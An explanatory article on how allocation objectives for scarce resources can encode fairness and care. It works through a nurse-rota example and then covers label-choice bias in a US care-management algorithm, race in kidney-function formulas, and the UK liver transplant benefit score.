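# Encoding fairness and care in the objectives of resource allocation systems

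## What an allocation objective is and how it can miss its purpose

An allocation problem arises when several people could benefit from something and there is not enough for all of them. Donor organs are the familiar example, but nurses' hours, places on care programmes and mortgage money also have to be allocated. Somebody has to decide who gets how much, and hospitals, public agencies and banks now leave part of that decision to a formula. Some systems use the formula to rank people and then work down the list, while others use it to score possible allocations and search for the one with the highest score.

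To set up an allocation problem, a designer specifies the scarce resource, the people who stand to gain or lose, and a number for how much each person gains from each possible share. That number is the person's benefit, or utility. The objective function is the formula the system is designed to maximize or minimize. Constraints are conditions that every permitted allocation must meet, even if meeting them worsens the objective's value. The supply of the resource is always a constraint, and there may be many others.

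### The general form

Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, put the whole problem in one line:

maximise W(u(d)) over all d in S

Here d is an allocation, a list of the amount each person receives. S is the set of feasible allocations, the ones the constraints permit. The function u turns an allocation into a list of each person's benefit, and the social welfare function W combines those benefits into one number. The goal is to find the feasible allocation that makes this number largest.

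Someone has to decide what each symbol stands for, as Chen and Hooker's example of mortgage lending shows. The people counted could be the loan applicants alone, or could also include the bank, its shareholders and the wider community. Chen and Hooker count only the applicants, for simplicity. The amount d for an applicant ranges from zero, a refusal, to the full sum requested. S reflects the bank's budget and the total risk it will tolerate. An applicant's benefit is the loan amount multiplied by the chance that the applicant will repay. In one of the two designs they describe, a separately trained model predicts that chance, and the step that sets the loan amounts takes the predictions as given.

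*A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) gives a medical version that shows how much depends on W. A hospital has a fixed budget, and each patient costs a certain amount to treat. Benefit is measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which are years of life, each multiplied by a score for health during that year. A patient's benefit is the QALYs they would have untreated, plus a gain if the hospital treats them. If W is the sum of all patients' benefits, the untreated part doesn't affect the choice, because it adds the same amount to the total whoever gets treated. Two patients with equal costs and equal gains are then interchangeable, even if one would otherwise die within the month and the other would live for decades. They are no longer interchangeable if W gives priority to people who are worse off.

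Ranking fits the same form. If every patient needs one unit of the resource, the units are interchangeable, and W is the total predicted gain, then serving patients from highest to lowest predicted gain until the supply runs out maximizes W.

### Two clinics and ten nurse-days

A regional health service has 10 nurse-days a week to divide between two clinics. A nurse-day at clinic A adds 4 units of health. A nurse-day at clinic B adds 1 unit, because the clinic is remote and the nurse spends much of the day on the road. The service's founders set it up to serve both places.

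In the notation above, d is a pair of numbers, the days at A and the days at B. S contains every pair of non-negative numbers that add up to at most 10, u multiplies the days at A by 4 and the days at B by 1, and W adds the two results. Each day moved from B to A raises the total by 3 units, so the allocation with the highest total puts all 10 days at A, which yields 40 units there and none at B. An even split would yield 20 and 5, a total of 25. The people around clinic B are left without a nurse, even though the arithmetic is correct and the software has not malfunctioned. This is a specification failure, a case in which the allocation satisfies the written objective but defeats its purpose.

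The rota can fail to serve the founders' purpose in four ways. First, the system may measure the wrong quantity. If it measures "health" by consultations completed, a proxy that is easy to count, the figures 4 and 1 reflect driving times more than illness. Second, the prediction of benefit may be wrong. If few nurses had ever worked at B, its records might be thin, and the system might forecast a gain of 1 unit when the true gain was 5. Third, the rule that combines benefits may leave something out. A plain total does not account for how the units are distributed, so it ranks 40 and 0 above 20 and 5. Fourth, the people being measured may respond to the system. Once the staff at A know that recorded gain per nurse-day determines next week's rota, they have a reason to book patients who improve quickly and to record every improvement generously.

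These faults need different repairs. In the example, the figures 4 and 1 are correct and nobody manipulates them, so the loss comes entirely from adding up the benefits. A larger dataset or a better forecasting model would produce the same rota. A welfare function that gives clinic B high priority also helps little if its input is the number of consultations.

Goodhart's law concerns how people respond to being measured. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that any regular pattern observed in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recounts that he was thinking of central banks that had targeted the measure of the money supply that had tracked incomes most steadily, and then saw that relationship break down the most. Marilyn Strathern gave the law its better-known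 wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Goodhart called his version of the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation, and it does not hold equally strongly everywhere. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal. They proved that the form depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur. Such gaps can come from a bad forecast as easily as from a padded record.

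### Fairness and care

People may object to the rota of 40 and 0 because B gets so much less than A, or because B gets nothing, which would be wrong even if A got nothing too. The first objection is about fairness, which here concerns how people compare with one another, and the second is about care, which concerns what the service owes each person regardless of that comparison. This sense of care is narrower than the one in care ethics, which, as Carse (1991) explains, centres on responsiveness to particular people and relationships.

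Philosophers call this the contrast between comparative and non-comparative justice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* illustrates it with a pie. Justice is comparative when John's rightful share depends on how many others have a claim and what the sharing rule is. If someone has already promised John the whole pie, justice is non-comparative, because facts about John are enough to determine what he is owed.

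An allocation can be comparatively fair even when it gives people less than the available resources allow. The philosopher John Broome holds that comparative fairness consists in satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. In *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, Wintein and Heilmann (2024) apply this to a debtor, Romeo, who owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio and has 40 left. Paying them 10 and 30 is fair. On Broome's formula, paying them 5 and 15 is equally fair, because Benvolio still receives three times as much as Abram, even though Romeo keeps 20. Broome accepts this consequence. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as saying that where all the candidates get the same quantity "fairness has been perfectly achieved", even if the quantity is nothing.

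The same thing can happen with the nurses. If the region cuts the service from 10 nurse-days to 2, giving each clinic one instead of five, the split is still equal, but one day may be too little for either clinic to run an adequate service. A rule that measures only the gap between clinics does not count that loss.

Wintein and Heilmann call a claim absolute when the distributor owes the whole amount regardless of what others can claim, and notional when the size of the part owed depends on the others' claims. Abram's claim is absolute, so something is still wrong when the fair payment leaves him 10 short. Wintein and Heilmann count this shortfall as a kind of unfairness, whereas Broome treats the duty to satisfy claims as separate from fairness. This disagreement is partly over a word, but the distinction gives someone writing a formula a useful test, which is whether checking that the system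 has treated clinic B properly requires any figures from clinic A. Checking a limit on the gap between the clinics requires them, while checking a promise of a nurse two days a week doesn't.

Fairness and care can conflict. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, several candidates deserve an honour about equally, but there are fewer honours than candidates. Honouring only some is unfair to the rest, while honouring nobody treats them all alike but gives each less than they deserve. The same problem arises, with more at stake, when two equally sick patients need one donor liver. A principle of "enough for each" is also incomplete, because it does not settle how to divide a surplus or whether, in a shortage, to bring as many people as possible up to "enough" or to keep the total shortfall small.

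### Objective terms and constraints

A designer who wants clinic B to have a nurse can add a term to the objective, or raise a weight, so that service at B earns more points. The designer can instead add a constraint that B gets a nurse for at least 2 days. A large enough gain elsewhere will outweigh the extra points, but it can't override the constraint, because the system considers only allocations that satisfy it.

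Suppose each unit of health at B carries a weight w, so that the objective becomes 4 times the days at A plus w times the days at B. If w is below 4, all ten days still go to A. If w is above 4, all ten go to B, and A is now the clinic without a nurse. If w is exactly 4, every division of the ten days scores 40, so they all tie. No weight makes 8 days at A and 2 at B the single best division, but the constraint selects it directly. That division produces 32 units of health at A and 2 at B, for a total of 34, which is 6 below the maximum.

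Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a general argument of this kind about machine learning, where developers often handle a requirement by adding a penalty with a fixed weight. For well-behaved (convex) problems, the right weight makes the required solution one of the best-scoring ones, though others may tie with it, as happens with the clinics when w is 4. For other problems there may be no such weight. Their example is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some limit between 0 and 1. The answer lies where sin x equals the limit. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising cos x + c sin x instead. The minimum is then at π/2 for any c below 1, which breaks the limit, and at 0 for any c above 1, which is well within the limit but makes cos x as large as it can be.

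Even when a suitable weight exists, finding it takes trial and error. A weight sets how much of one goal the system will trade for another, but the designer has to run the system to learn what level of service results. Ramirez and colleagues replicated an experiment in which developers wanted at least half of a neural network's parameters to be zero. Reaching that level by adjusting the penalty took seven full training runs, whereas a method that specifies the level directly can reach it in one.

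Their point about accountability probably matters more for a public service. Anyone can check "at least two nurse-days at B" against the rota, and changing the two to a one is a visible decision. Lowering w from 4.5 to 3.5 takes every nurse away from B, though it looks like fine-tuning. The same kind of shift can happen when nobody has changed the policy. If w is 5 and the gain from a nurse-day at A rises from 4 to 6, all of the week's nurse-days move from B to A.

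Fairness and care can each be written as a term in the objective or as a constraint. In Chen and Hooker's guide, fairness can be the objective W itself, or a constraint that W must reach some minimum while the system maximises something else. For care, a penalty of 10 units for each day below two at B would reproduce the rota of 8 and 2. But the penalty would also let the system trade what the service owes the people around B for gains at A. Once a nurse-day at A gained more than 11 units, moving B's days there would raise the score despite the penalty, and B would lose its nurse.

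A limit that no total can outweigh resembles Robert Nozick's side constraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that these forbid doing certain things to a person even for the sake of a better outcome for society. Everyone can obey such prohibitions at the same time by refraining from those acts. A guaranteed minimum of nursing has the same form, but somebody has to provide the nursing, and the supply can run out. If each clinic were guaranteed 6 days, the guarantees would add up to 12 days and no feasible allocation would exist.

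Even when the guarantees fit, their rigidity can sacrifice larger gains elsewhere. If an outbreak near clinic A raised the gain there to 40 units per nurse-day, the two-day minimum at B would, as designed, forgo 78 units. So it matters which conditions get this protection. *Preference-Based Constraint Handling for Multi-Objective Design-Decision Optimisation* (2026), a study of structural design, keeps a minimum safety margin fixed in all cases. It relaxes budget and schedule limits when no design can satisfy them all, and weighs the overrun against the design's other gains. Ramirez and colleagues similarly limit their argument to non-negotiable requirements and accept that weights may suit ordinary preferences better.

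## Choosing the measure of need

A system that gives priority to the people in greatest need requires a numerical measure of need, which health services seldom have. They have records of bills, appointments and diagnoses, so the designer picks one of these as a proxy and trains a model to predict it. The quantity a model learns to predict is called its target, or label.

The best-documented case of a badly chosen target comes from "high-risk care management" programmes in the United States, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated team of nurses and additional primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use software to find the patients who should have them. By industry estimates, this kind of software scores roughly 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*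 (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) draws on data that outside researchers rarely get, including a widely used commercial algorithm's scores, inputs and target, and the later medical records of the patients it scored.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues studied patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, comparing 6,079 who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White. Counting each patient once per year gave 11,929 and 88,080 records, respectively. All the patients had insurance, 71.2% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme that mainly serves people over 65.

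The algorithm calculated a risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, which list age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs. Race was not an input. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, their doctor received background information and a prompt to consider enrolling them.

The score did not measure need equally well for everybody, because Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Test results also showed more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia in Black patients than in White patients with the same score. Systolic blood pressure differed by 5.7 mmHg, and HbA1c, a marker of average blood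 sugar, differed by 0.6 percentage points. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that these gaps correspond to differences in the death rate of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

They also simulated how the gap affected places on the programme. The simulation compares the White patient just above the cut-off with the Black patient just below it. If the Black patient has more chronic conditions, the two swap places, and this repeats with the next pair until the patients at the margin are equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the swaps raise the Black share of those identified for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a programme of 1,000 places, 288 would go from White to Black patients. The rise is so large because the illness gap extends well beyond the few patients nearest the cut-off, so more than a third of the White patients in the programme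 have to leave before the next pair is equally ill.

The 46.5% measures the size of the disparity and does not predict what a better algorithm would do. The simulation uses illness counts from the year after the score, which are not available to any predictor, and it never replaces a healthy White patient with a sicker White one.

### How an accurate cost forecast misjudges need

The algorithm's target was each patient's total medical spending in the coming year, which it predicted well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared the scores only with spending would have found little wrong.

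Suppose Ann and Beth each have four chronic illnesses. Ann, who is White, sees a specialist whenever something goes wrong, and her care costs $2,000 per illness each year, or $8,000 in total. Beth, who is Black, has the same insurance, but she loses pay when she leaves work and the clinic is two bus rides away. Her care costs $1,600 per illness, or $6,400 in total. A perfect forecast of next year's spending gives Ann a score of 8,000 and Beth a score of 6,400. If the programme provides a nurse to everyone who scores 8,000 or above, Ann gets one and Beth does not. Beth would need a fifth illness to qualify, so patients like her who do get in are sicker than patients like Ann with the same score. Improving the model's accuracy would not help Beth, because the forecast is already perfect.

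The gap in the hospital's records was of a similar size. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients, or $1,144 less when the comparison held the specific illnesses constant. Black patients had higher average costs overall, $8,442 a year against $7,540, but the difference was small relative to their extra illness, an average of 1.90 active chronic illnesses against 1.20. They had less inpatient surgery and specialist care but more emergency visits and dialysis.

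Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons why equally ill people cost different amounts. Poorer patients may lack transport, time off or childcare even when insured. Discrimination and mistrust can also reduce the care that Black patients receive or seek. In a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors, those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

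The resulting error, called label-choice bias, is the difference between the ideal prediction, which nobody can observe, and the prediction of a model trained on the available label.

### Changing only the target

If the target is the cause, changing only the target should change who gets a place. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of the records, again without race, and tested them on the remaining third. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table shows what the top 3% of patients accounted for under each model.

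| Target of the model | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

On any one measure of cost or illness, the best and worst models differ by only 3 to 4 percentage points, yet the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from one model to another. A buyer who compared the models on predictive performance alone could easily have chosen any of them.

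Doctors' judgement did little to repair the damage. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Selecting the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from the same score bands would have produced 26.9%.

Obermeyer and colleagues took their analysis to the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated it on national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then replaced the algorithm's target with an index combining predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

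### Cost as a payer's target

An insurer could reply that the programme exists partly to save money, so it should predict cost. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the manufacturer's choice to predict cost was reasonable. It was also standard. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

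A patient's total cost is different from the part that a care management programme can reduce. These programmes save money by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, but they tend to increase spending on primary care and help at home. Someone on an expensive but stable course of treatment has a high total cost, and the programme may be able to reduce almost none of it.

In the experiment with the three models, the patients picked by the total-cost model accounted for 18.7% of avoidable costs, while those picked by the avoidable-cost model accounted for 21.5%, which is 15% more. Black patients made up 14.1% of the first group and 21.0% of the second. So an insurer that wants savings does better by predicting avoidable costs, which is also the less biased target. Even the patients picked by the model trained on illness accounted for 18.2% of avoidable costs, about as much as those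 picked by the total-cost model.

The total-cost model is still the better choice for an insurer setting aside money for next year's claims. Avoidable cost also retains some of the distortion, because patients who never reach a hospital generate no hospital bill. And a nurse may be unable to prevent the crises of a patient with high avoidable costs. Whether a nurse could prevent them is a question of cause and effect that no spending measure can settle.

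### Why extra inputs can make the score worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that giving a model more data can make it worse when its target is a proxy. Developers often add data when a model performs disappointingly.

Suppose a model predicts cost from diagnoses alone, and half the patients with four illnesses are like Ann and half are like Beth. Its best forecast is $7,200 for all of them. If it also uses last year's spending, it correctly predicts $8,000 for patients like Ann and $6,400 for patients like Beth. But it is now a worse measure of need, because its predictions differ for people who are equally ill. If proper care for four illnesses costs $8,000, the first model's prediction is $800 too low for everyone, a mean squared error of 640,000. The second model's prediction is correct for Ann and $1,600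 too low for Beth, a mean squared error of 1,280,000.

The general result has a short form:

change in mean squared error = V − 2C

V is the variance that the extra inputs add to the predictions for people who previously looked alike. C is the covariance, among those same people, between the new predictions and true need. The extra inputs reduce the error only if C is more than half of V. Since V cannot be negative, C must then be positive, so the inputs have to move the predictions towards true need. In the example, V is 800 squared, or 640,000, and C is zero because Ann and Beth have the same need.

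C can also be negative, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show with arrests, which courts use as a proxy for crime. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed area, where it takes fewer offences to get that record. If where people live has little effect on how they behave, the person in the heavily policed area has probably offended less and is less likely to offend again, but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to a model therefore improves its predictions of arrests but worsens its predictions of crime. When a model uses a single extra input linearly, the rule is to leave that input out if, with the other inputs held fixed, it is related to the proxy and to the true outcome in opposite directions.

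None of this applies when the proxy differs from the truth only by independent random noise. More information then generally helps, as developers expect.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict patients' future cost, using a synthetic copy of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team had released. The larger model had 150 inputs, including demographics and past spending, and the smaller had only the 128 that described current health. They then counted how many patients each model would enrol who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model would enrol more of these patients and more Black patients.

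### When a proxy misleads

In both examples, the proxy depends on something besides need. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl, 2024) gives a test for this based on a causal diagram. Where need causes the proxy, as illness causes spending, the proxy counts as unbiased if group membership does not help to predict it once need is known. Spending fails this test because, among equally ill people, race still predicts how much a health system spends.

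Some proxies come before the outcome of interest, as high blood pressure comes before heart failure. The test is then reversed, and group membership should not help predict the outcome once the proxy is known. Blood pressure would fail this test if one group had more heart failure than another at the same pressure, for instance because of untreated diabetes.

A developer who tries to make a model fair without questioning its prediction target can make it less fair. Mhasawade and colleagues trained a cost model without race on the synthetic data and found that White patients cost more than Black patients with the same score. Adding race as an input closed that gap at the 55th percentile but widened the gap in chronic conditions, because the model could predict the lower spending on Black patients more accurately.

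They detected the problem only because they had a second measure, the number of chronic conditions, which they treated as unbiased. They write that it is an open question how to detect a biased proxy without such a measure.

### Hospital relief and kidney function

In 2020 the US health department distributed the first $50 billion of general relief to hospitals and clinics hit by the Covid-19 pandemic, giving each about 2% of a year's past patient revenue. The department could obtain revenue figures quickly, but revenue reflects prices and insurance as well as the number of sick people. Two hospitals could have the same number of Covid patients, but one might have annual revenue of $500 million because most of its patients had well-paying private insurance, while the other had $250 million. The first would receive $10 million and the second $5 million. Revenue was a sensible proxy for the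 income hospitals lost when they cancelled routine operations, but a poor one for the cost of treating Covid patients, and it favoured hospitals that were already better funded.

The kidney-function formula had a different fault, in one of its inputs. Doctors judge kidney disease by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the speed at which the kidneys filter blood. Measuring GFR directly is difficult, so they estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and factors such as age and sex. Older formulas also included race, and for the same blood test result they gave Black patients a higher estimate, which indicates healthier kidneys. One common version multiplied Black patients' estimates by about 1.16.

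In the United States, a patient who is not yet on dialysis starts accruing waiting time for a kidney when their estimated kidney function falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate would have been 18 without the race term scored 20.9 with it, and had to get sicker before accruing any waiting time. The national transplant network barred hospitals from using the race term in 2022, and in 2023 it required them to identify the Black candidates affected and backdate their waiting time.

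Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) point out in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* that deleting the race term is not a complete answer. The term was meant to make the estimates match measured kidney function on average. Without it, the old formulas make Black patients look sicker than they typically are, which can lead to wrong diagnoses and unnecessary treatment. A later formula replaces race with cystatin C, another substance in the blood, and is approximately accurate for both groups. Coots and colleagues accept that policy makers may want greater parity in who receives kidneys, but argue that policy makers should face that trade-off directly instead of relying on an inaccurate estimate. Backdating has an advantage here because it changes a patient's place in the queue without changing the estimates that doctors use for diagnosis and drug treatment.

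### Products and rules since 2019

Five years after Obermeyer's study, Coots and colleagues still described predicting future medical expenses as a common strategy for filling care-management places. The 84% reduction in Obermeyer's study came from an experiment with the manufacturer, and the study ends with a plan to put improved health measures into a later version of the product.

A 2024 US regulation applies Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination, to "patient care decision support tools", a term that includes predictive algorithms. According to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*, organisations under the rule must take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when they use these tools. A court struck down the regulation's gender-identity provisions in October 2025, but a June notice in the Federal Register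 (2026) confirms that the rest remains in force.

KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) explains that the health department has stopped using disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. A policy has a disparate impact when it is neutral on its face but puts one group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. The care-management algorithm fits that description closely, since it ignored race and predicted its target accurately. A Title VI complaint about a similar product would probably now be harder to bring.

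Hospitals are also about to lose a source of information. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that since January 2025, federally certified health-record software has had to show users 31 facts about any predictive tool it offers, including its intended use, training data, validation and known limits. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a deregulatory rule published on October 28, 2026, removes that requirement, and most of its provisions take effect 60 days after publication. When the agency proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Yesil's *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* (2026) reports that Epic, a large supplier of health records, has promised to keep providing such documents voluntarily, but smaller developers will have no duty to do so.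 A hospital that buys a "risk score" may therefore have to find out for itself what the score predicts.

### A procedure for choosing the target

The designer should first describe the need in words that don't depend on the available data. "Patients whose chronic illnesses are likely to get out of control in the next year" is a better description than "high-risk patients", which leaves open what they are at risk of. The description should specify which conditions count. The Framingham Risk Score, an early heart calculator, predicted coronary heart disease but not heart failure, which Coots and colleagues note was more common among Black people. The description should also specify a time period, because a measure with a fixed horizon, such as the UK's five-year donor-liver score, leaves out whatever happens later.

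The next step is to list the candidate measures and what has to happen before each one appears in the records. For spending, the patient has to get an appointment and keep it, and someone has to send a bill. For a diagnosis, a doctor has to look for the disease. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) warns that medical data undercount illness among people with poor access to care, so the number of diagnosed conditions is a proxy too. If Black patients at Obermeyer's hospital had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap was larger than the recorded 4.8 against 3.8. Coots and colleagues make the same point about diabetes, which a survey measures much more accurately by giving everyone a blood test than by only asking whether a doctor has ever diagnosed it.

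The designer can then train a model on each candidate target and compare how sick different groups are at the same score, especially near the cut-off. The comparison needs signs of illness that are independent of the target, such as blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney tests. Hospitals mostly test people who attend, so it is worth testing a random sample of all patients. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting the true outcome for a subset of people, even if the subset is too small to train a model. This data can also show whether inputs such as past spending make the model better or worse. If one group is consistently sicker at the same score, the designer needs to replace the target or combine it with a more direct measure of health, as the manufacturer did.

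Sometimes no independent measure is available. Statistical corrections can be applied, but *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) cautions that they rely on strong assumptions about how the bias entered the data. Another option, which Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used for crime, is to simulate the true outcome under a wide range of assumptions and see which version of the model does best under each. If the best version depends on an assumption that nobody can check, the designer has good reason to collect a direct measure of need before scoring anyone.

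## Predicting who will benefit

A measure of need shows how badly off someone is, but not how much the resource would help, because some very ill people would recover with treatment and others would not. To estimate the benefit, a system has to compare how a person would fare with the resource and without it, even though only one of those outcomes will happen.

The UK's National Liver Offering Scheme makes this comparison each time a donor liver becomes available. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates donated organs, introduced the scheme in March 2018. Before then, livers went to transplant centres by geographical zone, and each centre chose the recipient by estimated need, according to Allen, Taylor and colleagues in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024). As far as they know, the scheme was the first anywhere to offer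 organs based on a statistical prediction of benefit. NHS Blood and Transplant's web page *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists two expected results, more years of life from the donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

### Need, utility and benefit

The working group that designed the scheme started in November 2013. According to the current allocation policy, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group's task was to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals that the NHS considered: prioritising the sickest patients (need), those who will live longest after a transplant (utility), or those who will gain the most extra days of life from one (benefit).

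The goals can pick three different people, as these invented patients show.

| Patient | Days alive in the next five years without a transplant | Days alive with one | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 100 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Sam | 400 | 1,500 | 1,100 |
| Tom | 1,100 | 1,700 | 600 |

Ruth gets the liver if the goal is need, Tom gets it if the goal is utility, and Sam gets it if the goal is benefit.

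Most national schemes allocate livers by need. This approach is easy to understand, and doctors can predict fairly well who will die without a transplant, but the sickest patients may not live as long afterwards. Allocating by utility gets the most life after surgery from each liver, but it leaves the sickest to die waiting, and doctors find survival after a transplant hard to predict. Benefit is a compromise between the two. The British Liver Trust calls it the hardest goal to check. This makes sense because the score depends on both predictions, and an error in either one affects the result.

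In November 2014 the working group recommended allocating by benefit, the difference between survival after transplant and survival on the waiting list. Allen and colleagues report that the developers had simulated allocation by each survival measure alone and by benefit, and had judged that benefit gave the best results for deaths and years of life.

### How the score works

The transplant benefit score (TBS) is a subtraction:

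TBS = M2 − M1

M2 is the number of days the patient can expect to live during the next five years with the liver on offer, and M1 is the number they can expect to live on the waiting list without a transplant. The model calculates each number by adding up the patient's chance of being alive on each day. Someone certain to survive the first year, with a 50% chance of being alive on every day of the other four, can expect 365 + 730, or about 1,095 days. Neither M1 nor M2 can exceed 1,826 days, the length of the five years.

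M2 depends on the donor as well as the patient, so the computer recalculates the score for every liver, using 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor. It considers patients with a compatible blood group whose weight is within 20 kg of the donor's. The liver is offered first to the patient with the highest score, then to the next patient if the first one's doctors decline it.

The TBS allocates only some livers. Patients with sudden liver failure and several smaller groups come first. When a liver reaches the main adult list, there is a 10% chance that the computer offers it to patients with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, who are ranked by waiting time. Livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped (circulatory death) go to the nearest transplant centre, which chooses the recipient. The TBS therefore applies mostly to adults with chronic liver disease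 or liver cancer, and to livers from donors who died after brain injury. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) reports 6,623 liver transplants from the scheme's start to September 2025, roughly a third of which the TBS allocated directly.

The developers built both predictions from data on past patients. The original waiting-list model used 4,827 people who joined the list between 2006 and 2012, and the post-transplant model used 3,484 transplants from the same years, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), the methods paper for a later update. The waiting-list model is a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool for survival data. It starts from a baseline curve, which gives a reference patient's chance of still being alive after each number of days, and scales the risk of death up or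 down for other patients according to factors such as age and blood tests. An error in the baseline curve therefore affects the prediction for every patient the model scores. For patients without cancer, the reference is a 51-year-old man with alcohol-related liver disease who is well enough to live at home.

### The five-year limit and younger patients

The TBS favours older patients over younger ones, although a score based on years of life gained might be expected to favour the young, who have more years to gain. In a study published in 2024, researchers took the records of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease who had attended the transplant unit in Edinburgh since 2002. They kept the 1,808 who had complete data and were ill enough for the transplant list, added representative synthetic patients, and calculated how the TBS would score them. They found the following medians.

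| | Ages 25–49 | Ages 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted days without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by three standard measures of severity. One of these was UKELD, the British score based on blood tests, on which both groups had a median of 56. Yet three-quarters of the younger patients had a TBS of 1,095 or less, while three-quarters of the older ones had 1,116 or more. Some older patients could reach a TBS likely to bring an offer with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, but many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. The American and Eurotransplant systems, which the researchers also modelled, did not prioritise by age.

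In the table, the groups are 598 days apart without a transplant but only 26 days apart with one, so most of the difference comes from survival without a transplant. Most people who receive a liver survive the five years, whatever their age, so M2 is close to the maximum for nearly everyone and varies little. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, conclude that the score mostly measures need, which they find ironic because predicting survival after transplant was the main argument for the new system.

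What the limit leaves out is everything after year five. An illustrative calculation, with invented figures for those later years, shows how much that can matter. Take a younger and an older patient who have the median predictions in the table. Within five years the younger gains 1,573 − 861 = 712 days and the older gains 1,599 − 263 = 1,336, so the older patient gets the liver. Now remove the limit, and assume that:

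- 85% of transplant patients of either age are alive after five years
- younger survivors then live another 20 years on average, and older survivors another 12
- without a transplant, 20% of younger patients reach year five and live two more years on average, while no older patient gets that far.

| | Younger patient | Older patient |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a transplant | 1,573 + 6,205 = 7,778 | 1,599 + 3,723 = 5,322 |
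| Days without one | 861 + 146 = 1,007 | 263 |
| Gain without the limit | 6,771 | 5,059 |

The younger patient now comes first. This result doesn't depend much on the exact figures. With the other assumptions unchanged, the younger patient comes first as long as younger survivors live at least about two and a half years longer after year five than older ones do.

A time limit gives full weight to days before it and none to days after it. In the example, the younger patient comes first if a day after year five is worth more than about 27% of a day before it. Reasonable people could choose a weight on either side of that figure. Later years might be given less weight because predictions twenty years ahead are much less certain, and because a patient with 263 days left may die before another liver arrives, whereas one with 861 days has more time to wait. Those reasons need to be argued for,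 but the developers chose five years mainly because, in words that Narayanan and colleagues quote, data for that period "were readily available" and longer follow-up was not.

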